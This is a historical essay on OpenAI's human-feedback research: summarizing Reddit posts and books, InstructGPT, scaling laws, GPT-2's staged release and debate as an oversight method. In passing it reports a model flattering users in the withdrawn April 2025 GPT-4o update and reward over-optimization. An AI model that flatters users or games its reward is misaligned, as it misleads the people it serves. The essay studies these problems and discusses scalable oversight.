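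The team submitted the paper to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the reviews, published as NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), reviewers praised the experiments, but several complained that the method was nearly the same as in 2019. The team agreed, but answered that novelty wasn't the aim and that the paper's contribution was to get very strong results from a technique that had received little attention.

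One reviewer argued that human feedback would be pointless if training on ROUGE worked as well, and thought nobody had checked. The team pointed to its appendix, where optimising ROUGE did much worse. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the better summaries from the best feedback model.

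The same reviewer asked whether the team had tested its claim that collecting labels in batches was better than collecting them during training. It hadn't, so the criticism is fair. The team tested the effects of model size and separate networks, but it changed the batches and the treatment of labelers at the same time. Another reviewer said that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". The team disagreed, arguing that the usual practice of hiring anonymous workers online and barely speaking to them was holding the field back, as its own 2019 paper had shown. It conceded that the effect of such practices is hard to isolate. After reading the reply, that reviewer raised the paper's score from 2 to 6, and the NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance for the strength of the results.

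### A baseline for oversight

The Reflection team existed to work on tasks that people can't judge, but people could judge these summaries. The posts were at most 512 tokens long, so a labeler could read one in a couple of minutes and check every claim in a summary against it. The project tested whether a model would learn what people want when they can recognise it. The model largely did, once the researchers had taken enough care over the labelers' judgments.

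The rest of the programme depended on that result. Debate and amplification are meant to produce better judgments, which help only if a model can learn from them. If the 2020 policy had failed, it would have been hard to tell whether later failures came from the oversight method or the training. The result also gave the team a baseline for more ambitious methods.

The experiment doesn't show how a policy behaves when its mistakes are hard to see. Stiennon and colleagues said they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training models to help evaluate it. They also said their method can't determine what a model ought to do. They could use their own judgment as the standard for a good summary, but on questions where people disagree, they thought the groups affected should help define good behavior.

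### From summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI soon applied the method to almost everything its customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. Four of the Reflection team's seven members co-wrote the paper, though Christiano had left OpenAI by the time it appeared.

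The training again had three stages: imitation, reward modeling and PPO. About 40 contractors wrote the examples and judged the model's responses, now ranking four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, and the reward model's loss was the 2020 formula averaged over all the pairs in a ranking.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training with human feedback also made the models worse at some standard language tests, which Ouyang and colleagues mostly fixed by mixing in some of the original pretraining. They wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences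 of their labelers and researchers, not with human values in general.

When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers and to "well-known over-optimization issues", citing the 2020 summarisation paper. Both problems had already appeared in the Reddit summaries. Researchers still argue about whether turning the technique into a product was good for safety.

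### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

For a year or two, InstructGPT's three stages were the standard recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how developers then added to the recipe and rearranged it. In 2024 several replaced reinforcement learning on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Too much optimization can still reduce quality under such methods, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the rise and fall.

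The larger change came in 2025, when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a central training method. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so the method uses no model of human preferences. By 2026 many developers were training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training one general model to reproduce what each specialist does best.

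Human preferences still matter for everything a program can't check. According to the RLHF Book, RLHF dominates the stage of training that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it beside verifiable rewards and a newer approach in which a language model grades each response against a rubric, or written list of criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that reward models trained on preferences work for almost any task but are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an answer that a program can check. Developers increasingly combine these methods.

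Preference rewards can still go wrong in widely used products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The data-labeling company Toloka attributes this to an extra reward based on user feedback. If so, users rewarded the flattery even though they could read the replies in full, as the Reddit labelers could.

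## Summarizing whole books by breaking them into parts

Labelers could check a summary of a Reddit post in only minutes, but they needed more than 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to write a summary. In September 2021 Wu and colleagues described training a model to summarize whole books with the help of labelers who hadn't read the books. This was the group's first test of decomposition with real people and large language models. Christiano had left OpenAI by the time the paper came out.

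### From passages to a book

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible. The model summarizes each passage, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary is left. The GPT-3 models used in the project could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a whole book.

A novel of 120,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, is fairly typical for the project. With the paper's usual group sizes and length limits, it would go through four levels:

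| Level | Calls to the model | What each call summarizes | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 20 | 10 summaries, up to 1,280 tokens | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, up to 1,344 tokens | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | 3 summaries, up to 1,152 tokens | 384 tokens |

That makes 224 calls, and the final summary is about a three-hundredth of the book's length. A book ten times as long would need about ten times as many calls and one more level, but no call would have to cover more text.

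Passages from late in a book make little sense alone, so the team also gave the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The team first tried separate models for the two lowest levels, but then used one model at every level because that worked better.

### How a labeler judges a step

The labeler first reads the text that the model has just summarized. This is a short passage at the lowest level, and three summaries that fit on a couple of pages at the top level of the example. The labeler then compares two of the model's summaries of that text. Labelers are instructed to judge whether each summary covers what matters, is accurate and makes sense by itself. At higher levels, they also consider whether it describes larger themes instead of listing events.

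In 2020, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. This time, the team asked labelers to judge how good each summary was for its length, and length no longer had a significant effect on their judgments.

At the lowest level, labelers took about two and a half minutes to read a passage, four minutes to write a summary, and one and a half minutes to compare two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which brought the total time per comparison below two minutes. In the time the team spent collecting about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

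The drawback of this faster method is that the labeler takes the lower summaries as true. If one of them wrongly states that a character has died, a labeler at the next level is supposed to reject a summary in which she is alive. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something seemed wrong. They chose the simpler method because the models could read so little at once, and because the alternative would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

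The team trained the model using the 2020 method. They began with the opening passages of each book, moved on to the first level-1 summary once the passage summaries looked reasonable, and then used the whole tree. Each summary was rewarded separately, so an omission that ruined a higher-level summary did not reduce the reward for the lower-level summary where it occurred.

### Ratings by people who had read the books

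For the main test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had seen. Two labelers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model had 175 billion parameters. Over 15% of its summaries scored 5, and just over 5% scored 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than the labelers'.

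Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at this size, and had a smaller advantage with a model of 6 billion parameters. But the reinforcement-learning models had also trained on much more data, so the team ran a fairer test with the smaller model on the opening passages. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitating 10,000 written summaries. Training on 10,000 of each did significantly better than imitating 20,000 summaries, and each comparison took only about a third as long to collect as a summary. The same labelers supplied both kinds of data, so the advantage came from the comparisons and not from more careful labelers, a possibility the Reddit experiment had left open.

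The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the best model scored 43.2 on a version of ROUGE, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system. But ROUGE had been a poor measure of quality in 2020, and the team couldn't rule out that some of BookSum was in GPT-3's pretraining data.

NarrativeQA is a benchmark of questions about books and film scripts. A separate model given only the summaries scored 21.6 on another version of ROUGE, well below the best earlier result of 32.0. OpenAI had to correct its original claim about the benchmark. GPT-3, given no summary, matched or beat the best published results on most measures. It evidently already had information about many of the works, so a good score on this test does not necessarily mean the summary was good.

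Models trained only on the first part of the tree summarized whole books about as well as those trained on all of it, even though training on the upper levels should have helped most there. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. One possible cause was that poor summaries from the lower levels made the labelers' job harder, since labelers agreed less often when the text they worked from was incoherent.

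### What got lost between levels

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Labelers complained most often, and most seriously, that the model confused characters. *In an Instant* is about a girl named Finn who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one of the model's summaries, the crash kills her friend Mo, who later turns up at a wedding and sends someone to dance with her mother. Readers gave that summary 2 out of 7. Each sentence could pass as a summary of some part of the book, but nobody in the procedure compared the sentences with the whole book.

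Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, because errors from every level ended up in them. In the four-level example, a fact reaches the final summary only if four summaries in a row keep it. If each keeps it 80% of the time, the fact has a 41% chance of surviving.

Other errors came from reading a passage without its context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model wrote that it was for marriage. The summary of an early passage in a detective story may also leave out a detail that matters only at the end. The hardest case is a theme that builds through small hints, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each hint may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if the resentment is what the book is about.

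These failures are evidence against factored cognition, and Ought's film-review experiment had the same trouble with scattered evidence. But cutting a book every 600 tokens is about the crudest possible way to break it up. The procedure included no way for the summarizer of chapter two to ask someone who had read chapter one about an unfamiliar character.

A small side experiment suggests that giving the model the question beforehand would have helped. The team ran the procedure again with a question from NarrativeQA added at every step, so that the model could look for the answer as it went. By the researchers' own count, the final output correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But every new question required another pass through the whole tree. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) found a similar effect in a far stronger model, Qwen3.5-Flash. The model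 answered 72.6% of questions correctly from documents of about 15,000 tokens, and 85.9% from its own short summaries written with the question in view.

Some of the loss came from summarizing without knowing what would matter later. Wu and colleagues thought a learned decomposition might fix some of the problems, but they doubted it would fix all of them. They had in mind cases like a theme made of tiny hints.

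### Which parts of amplification the project used

The project kept the central step of iterated amplification, in which a person uses the model's answers to smaller tasks to help supervise a larger one. It left out much of the rest of the 2018 design by Christiano and colleagues.

| | 2018 proposal | 2021 book project |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the task | A person, or a model imitating that person | A program that cuts text by length |
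| What the model learns from | Answers by a person helped by copies of the model | Summaries written by people, then people's comparisons |
| Order of training | All levels from the start | Lowest level first |
| How the finished model works | It answers alone | It runs the whole tree for each book |

The first row lists the most important omission. The 2018 experiments had left open whether people can choose subquestions well, and the book project couldn't settle this because nobody in it chose any. The project did use people where the 2018 experiments had used short programs, and it replaced the puzzles with a task that has no single right answer.

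Training one model to go straight from book to summary would have required a far longer context and saved little of the computation, most of which goes into reading the passages.

Decomposition also helped the labelers less than it should in theory. The lower-level summaries saved them time, but anyone willing to spend 12 hours reading the book could judge its summary better without them. The project was a good test because readers could check the results, but it doesn't show that decomposition lets people supervise work beyond their own ability. OpenAI later gave finding all the flaws in a large codebase as an example of a task that would be much harder for people to evaluate.

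### Whole books in one pass

Other researchers soon used the same procedure without special training. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to summarize 100 recent books in parts and merge the results. They also had it read each book in order while updating a running summary. Annotators marked 353 confusing passages in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones, although the running summaries contained more detail.

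Models can now read most novels whole, so length alone is no longer a reason to split them. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels, the longest 488,101 tokens, and matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. GPT 5.4 left out 17% of chapters on average, even though half of its prompts gave only the title and author. The human-written summaries on Wikipedia left out 22%. Most of the models gave too much weight to endings, and more so when they had the full text, whereas the 2021 model had leaned towards the beginning.

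Reading a whole book at once hasn't always produced better summaries than merging summaries of its parts. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, used Llama 3.1, which can read about 128,000 tokens. On recent novels, its merged summaries matched expert-written ones better than its one-pass summaries did. Merging worked better still when the model could also see relevant sentences from the book at each step, which is close to what Wu and colleagues had wanted for their labelers. In a check of one novel, this raised the share of correct claims from 59% to 73%. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, found that two models with million-token contexts usually wrote fuller summaries of classics from the text than from memory, with exceptions including *Ulysses*. The 2021 method is no longer necessary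 for summarizing an ordinary novel with a current model.

A one-pass summary is still hard for a labeler to check. It leaves no tree of smaller summaries, so a person who doubts a sentence can't trace it to a passage. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of such summaries by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. Even so, checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. About 90% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model, were faithful to the book. It was also the best automatic checker when given the whole book, but it was too unreliable at spotting false claims to replace the readers.

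Later models are better at checking summaries. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell accurate summaries of novel excerpts, each around 100,000 tokens long, from summaries containing errors. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%, GPT-5.2 74% and DeepSeek-v4-flash 83%, and the newest models may well do better. The researchers also tried splitting each summary into short pieces and checking each one against the most relevant part of the book. This barely changed GPT-5.2's score but lowered that of an older model, DeepSeek-v3, from 67% to 50%, probably because it made too many mistakes on the individual pieces.

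## The safety researchers' part in GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws

The models that summarized whole books were versions of GPT-3, which people from OpenAI's safety teams had helped build. A few of them also worked on oversight methods, while others mainly built models, though they too worried about where AI was heading. Between 2019 and 2020 they measured how language models improve with size and then trained the largest one yet. People who fear advanced AI still disagree about whether they should have done so.

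### Who built what

The best record of the safety researchers' part is in two of the papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), both describe what their authors did. The GPT-2 announcement only lists names.

| Person | GPT-2 (2019) | Scaling laws (January 2020) | GPT-3 (May 2020) |
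|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-wrote the announcement | Gave guidance throughout | Designed and led the research |
| Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish | None listed | Led the research | Predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and helped choose its size and data |
| Tom Brown | None listed | Helped write the model code | Helped build the models and ran training experiments |
| Tom Henighan | None listed | Tested an older kind of network | Helped build the test tasks |
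| Benjamin Mann | None listed | None listed | Helped build the models, ran training experiments and prepared data |
| Jeff Wu | Co-wrote the announcement | Helped prepare the text data | Helped build the models |
| Daniel Ziegler | None listed | None listed | Helped build the models |
| Jack Clark | Co-wrote the announcement | None listed | Led the analysis of ethical impacts |
| Amanda Askell | Co-wrote the May update | None listed | Ran the human evaluations with a colleague |
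| Miles Brundage | Co-wrote the announcement and update | None listed | Not an author |

Amodei is the main link between the models and the oversight research. He co-wrote the papers on preferences, debate, amplification and Reddit summaries, and on his website he says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Credit for GPT-2 is harder to divide, since Alec Radford is listed first on the announcement. In *Organizational update from OpenAI*, OpenAI (2020) called Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of the company, co-leaders of its research direction. The GPT-3 paper describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling.

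Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Mann wrote none of the group's main papers on oversight, but Brown had co-written the 2017 preference paper. Wu and Ziegler did both kinds of work, and were the only two of the Reflection team's seven members in 2020 to co-write the GPT-3 paper. Its acknowledgments list four of the others: Christiano for early discussions of scaling (along with Irving, who had left the company), Ouyang for advice on the human evaluations, Lowe for comments on drafts, and Voss for help running tests. They do not list Stiennon, the seventh member.

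Several of the people who built the models later founded Anthropic. In a conversation the company published, one co-founder says the scaling work took place within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that a group at OpenAI strongly believed both that more computation would keep improving models, almost without end, and that "you needed something in addition to just scaling the models up". They were running a competing AI company by the time they gave these accounts, so they have a reason to remember scaling and safety as closely connected. But Amodei's name is on both kinds of paper from the time, which fits what they say.

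### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. It had some ability to translate, summarize and answer questions without training for those specific tasks. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its samples were reasonable, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

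OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. One of Anthropic's founders remembers sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it actually worked.

The company called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it settled on a staged release, with larger versions following as it learned more.

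| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could be misused |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(The first announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

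Outside researchers tested some of the fears during those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average rating was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said in its final release post that the small increase between the last two made it more willing to publish the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

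OpenAI's own detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company didn't consider that enough. If such a program also flagged 5% of human writing by mistake, and one post in a hundred came from a machine, people would have written about five out of six flagged posts.

In August OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged releases, and that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. The Next Web was less respectful when the final version came out, answering the title of its article, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), with "It's out now". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that staged release "sparked debate among some" and that others still recommended it.

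*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, also found minimal misuse. That doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile, since there might have been little misuse because of the delay or because GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. Clark later seemed to lean towards thinking the timing was wrong. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing the decision to a financial trade, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

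### How loss falls with scale

While OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2, Kaplan and McCandlish were studying how much better a larger model would be. They measured performance by the loss, the error that pretraining reduces. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in a test text, averaged over the text. A loss of 2.3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

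They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. If a model has plenty of data and trains for long enough, its loss depends on its number of parameters, $N$, in a simple way:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a cut of about 16%, so the loss at 15 billion parameters is about 1.93. In effect, this reduces the uncertainty about the next token from ten equally likely options to about seven.

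Kaplan and colleagues found formulas of the same form for the amount of training data, $D$, and the amount of computation, $C$. Each formula applies when the other resources aren't limiting the model's performance.

| What limits the model | Formula | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$ | 16% | 9,100 times |
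| Data, in tokens | $L(D) = (D_c/D)^{0.095}$ | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Computation, used as efficiently as possible | $L(C) = (C_c/C)^{0.050}$ | 11% | 1 million times |

The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ have no deep meaning, since they depend on how the researchers cut text into tokens. The exponents matter more. They are small, so the loss falls steadily but each further drop takes a large increase in model size, data or computation. The trend for computation held over eight orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending at the top, although the researchers knew that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

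The model's shape, meaning its depth and width, hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. This made planning easier, because researchers could predict a large model's loss from small ones without first finding the perfect design.

The paper also recommended putting most of any extra computation into a bigger model and stopping training well before the model has learned all it can. Ten times the data reduces the loss more than ten times the parameters, as the table shows, but a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss after training on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, and the data only as $C^{0.27}$.

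The idea of smooth improvement wasn't new. Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that he had seen "very smooth trends" while working on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company, which he joined in 2014. The GPT-3 paper cites three other studies with similar findings for language models, one of them from 2017. The 2020 scaling laws paper added a set of exponents that anyone could apply to their own budget.

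### GPT-3 as a test of the laws

A formula fitted to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters might fail for larger ones. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. According to Big Technology, Amodei had 50–60% of OpenAI's computing power for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars.

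The trend continued over another hundredfold increase in computation, with perhaps a slight bend at the end. But the laws predict only the loss, and a model could in principle get better at predicting text by picking up trivial patterns. So the researchers also tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks. They described each task in words, gave the model no examples, one, or as many as would fit (usually 10 to 100), and let it continue the text without changing its parameters.

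| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |

The best earlier systems for the three question tests had been trained specifically for the task, and most could look up documents. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 18 points. Other researchers had found that doubling a model's size added only 1.5 points, and had argued that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". About 10 of the 18 points came from showing GPT-3 examples, which made clear that the answer had to be a single word, but showing examples lowered the smallest model's score.

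GPT-3 was clearly weak at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A bug had also left some test questions in its training data, and by the time the team noticed, retraining the model was too expensive. The researchers estimated that this made little difference to most scores, and they left out or flagged the results it might have distorted.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop held some months later. Participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data, and several expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3.

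GPT-3 could also write news articles that people found hard to tell from real ones. Concern about this ability had been one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-2. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in stages, but it kept GPT-3 on its own servers. Soon after the paper, it launched its first commercial product, an API through which customers send text to the model and get its reply. OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the model, which it couldn't have done after publishing the parameters. It could also charge for access, so it is hard to say how much the decision was motivated by safety and how much by revenue.

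### The corrected advice on model size

The advice to put most new computation into larger models turned out to be wrong. Researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

| Advice for 100 times the computation | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
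| DeepMind (2022) | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used the same amount of computation as for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times as large, but four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

The result implies a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the computation used for GPT-3 could have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better, and it would certainly have needed much less computation to run.

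*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the mistake to two choices. Kaplan and colleagues studied fairly small models, and they left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers because the trend looked cleaner without them. These parameters are a large share of a small model's total, so omitting them distorted the trend.

Developers now often ignore the 2022 rule too, for a different reason. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a popular model may cost far more to run than to train, and a smaller one is cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained its small Llama 3 8B model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter.

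Researchers are still revising the formulas. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that parameters should grow in step with data measured in bytes, since the amount of text in a token depends on how a developer divides it. *Skaling* (2026) combines the exponents from 2022 with the way the 2020 paper tied model size to data. On one large collection of training runs, this cut prediction error for larger models by about two-thirds but barely helped with the furthest extrapolations. The 2020 paper's basic finding, that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale, has held up much better than its advice.

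### Did safety research need models this large?

In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one says that human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Another remembers a common worry at the time that a powerful AI might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with people. A language model would at least have to learn much of what people take for granted.

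The oversight group's history supports part of this. The group made no progress with preference training on language before GPT-2. It had to use pictures and human players to study debate, and its book project required a model that could write a passable summary of a passage.

But it supports scaling only up to a point. The group learned about the "smart copier" from a model with 774 million parameters and measured overoptimization with models of 1.3 billion. A model about the size of GPT-2 was enough for most of what the group discovered about human feedback. The book project is the best counterexample, because reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage over imitation with 175 billion parameters than with 6 billion.

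The safety researchers' need for a large model also didn't require OpenAI to tell everyone how to build one. The company could have trained GPT-3, experimented on it and published only the safety results. Its GPT-2 announcement quoted its charter, which said it expected safety concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Less than a year later, it published the scaling exponents and advice on how best to use a given amount of computing power. Its caution over GPT-2 was mainly about misuse by criminals and propagandists, and did little to stop rival laboratories from copying the approach.

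The founders also defend the scaling laws as forecasts. If powerful AI was coming sooner than most people thought, someone had to show it, and smooth curves were more convincing than warnings. According to one founder, forecasting mattered "to be able to have us taken seriously" and to have safety taken seriously as a problem. This argument seems right but incomplete. A reliable forecast that a bigger model will perform better is also a good reason to pay for one, and the people best placed to act on it were other AI developers.

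### Did it speed up the race?

The online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* links to a post from August 2020, three months after GPT-3, titled "Will OpenAI's work unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI?" When Amodei and others left that winter, one participant in the discussion took it as a sign that OpenAI was having "more of a negative impact on AI risk".

Later critics also make a broader case against the people who left. They argue that researchers who feared advanced AI shouldn't have been the ones to prove that scaling worked, and that doing so left the world with fewer years to prepare. In these critics' view, careful releases don't make up for this, because the demonstration itself was what competitors needed.

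There is some evidence that competitors in effect followed the 2020 advice, including its mistake. By March 2022, when DeepMind published its correction, at least three models from other developers were larger than GPT-3: Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. DeepMind's researchers said all these models had too little data because of the "recent focus on scaling language models".

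The usual reply is that somebody else would have done it. Other companies were certainly scaling up language models. In the year or so after GPT-2, the largest model of this type grew from 1.5 billion parameters to 8 billion at Nvidia, 11 billion at Google and then 17 billion at Microsoft, an elevenfold increase. If growth had continued at that rate without OpenAI, someone would have reached 175 billion in early 2021, eight or nine months after GPT-3.

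This is a crude estimate and probably too low. Nvidia's model was a larger copy of GPT-2, so OpenAI had already influenced the trend. The next tenfold step was also much more expensive, and it isn't obvious that another company would have paid for it without the scaling laws or a leader as convinced as Amodei. Even Gwern, a writer who had long argued that scaling would work, thought after GPT-3 that few organizations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". That makes it hard to blame OpenAI's researchers for not fully foreseeing the reaction, but it also suggests that not all other laboratories were about to do the same thing anyway.

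OpenAI would surely have built larger models without a safety team, since Radford was the first to show that language models could learn a task from a few examples, and Sutskever wanted to scale them early on. Without Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, it would probably have done so later, or less boldly. The case for blaming Christiano, Irving and the others who worked on oversight is much weaker, because discussing scaling and checking evaluations can't have made GPT-3 arrive much sooner.

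The people who did the work haven't apologized for it. A founder of Anthropic, describing to the Future of Life Institute what the team was known for, mentioned GPT-3 and scaling laws first, before its safety research. The researchers argue that people who take the risks seriously do more good at the front of the field, where they can study the strongest models and set an example. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic says it wants to "differentially accelerate" safety work, meaning to speed it up more than capabilities. The scaling laws don't clearly meet that standard, because they helped both, and nobody has shown that they helped safety more.

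Clark told Big Technology in 2025 that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this has to worry about safety. In the same profile, Amodei said he had always wanted a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He also gave a reason for wanting progress that is unrelated to safety. His father died in 2006 of an illness that was fatal in about half of cases, and within four years a new treatment cured 95%. He said he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. Someone who expects AI to produce cures like that will count some of the speed-up in AI progress as a benefit, and so may judge GPT-3 differently from a critic who sees the same dangers.

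## How the team chose its projects and where researchers disagreed

Between 2017 and 2021 the oversight researchers trained simulated robots, staged arguments about icebergs and paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. In March 2019 Irving explained to the Future of Life Institute how such projects fitted together. The group wanted to learn a model of what people want, then train agents to perform well according to that model. This involved working out how to learn from few examples and unreliable data, and studying how people respond to questions. The method also had to keep working when the agent was more capable than its supervisors.

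### Starting with questions and answers

Answering questions was the common task because almost any other job can be turned into it. Someone who wants a system to act can ask it at every step what to do next. Irving planned to use advanced AI this way for slower decisions, where people could take a minute to question the system, rather than for fast work such as driving.

The task also gave the group a simple starting point. In what Irving called "zero step debate", a model answers a question and a person judges the answer, which is just preference training. The next stage adds one counterargument. The same language model can write both the answer and the counterargument, earning a reward first for answering well and then for exposing a flaw in the answer. Irving hoped that because each stage used standard methods, safety researchers could adopt each advance in language modeling as it arrived.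 Under this plan, the work on summaries in 2019 and 2020 was the first stage of debate.

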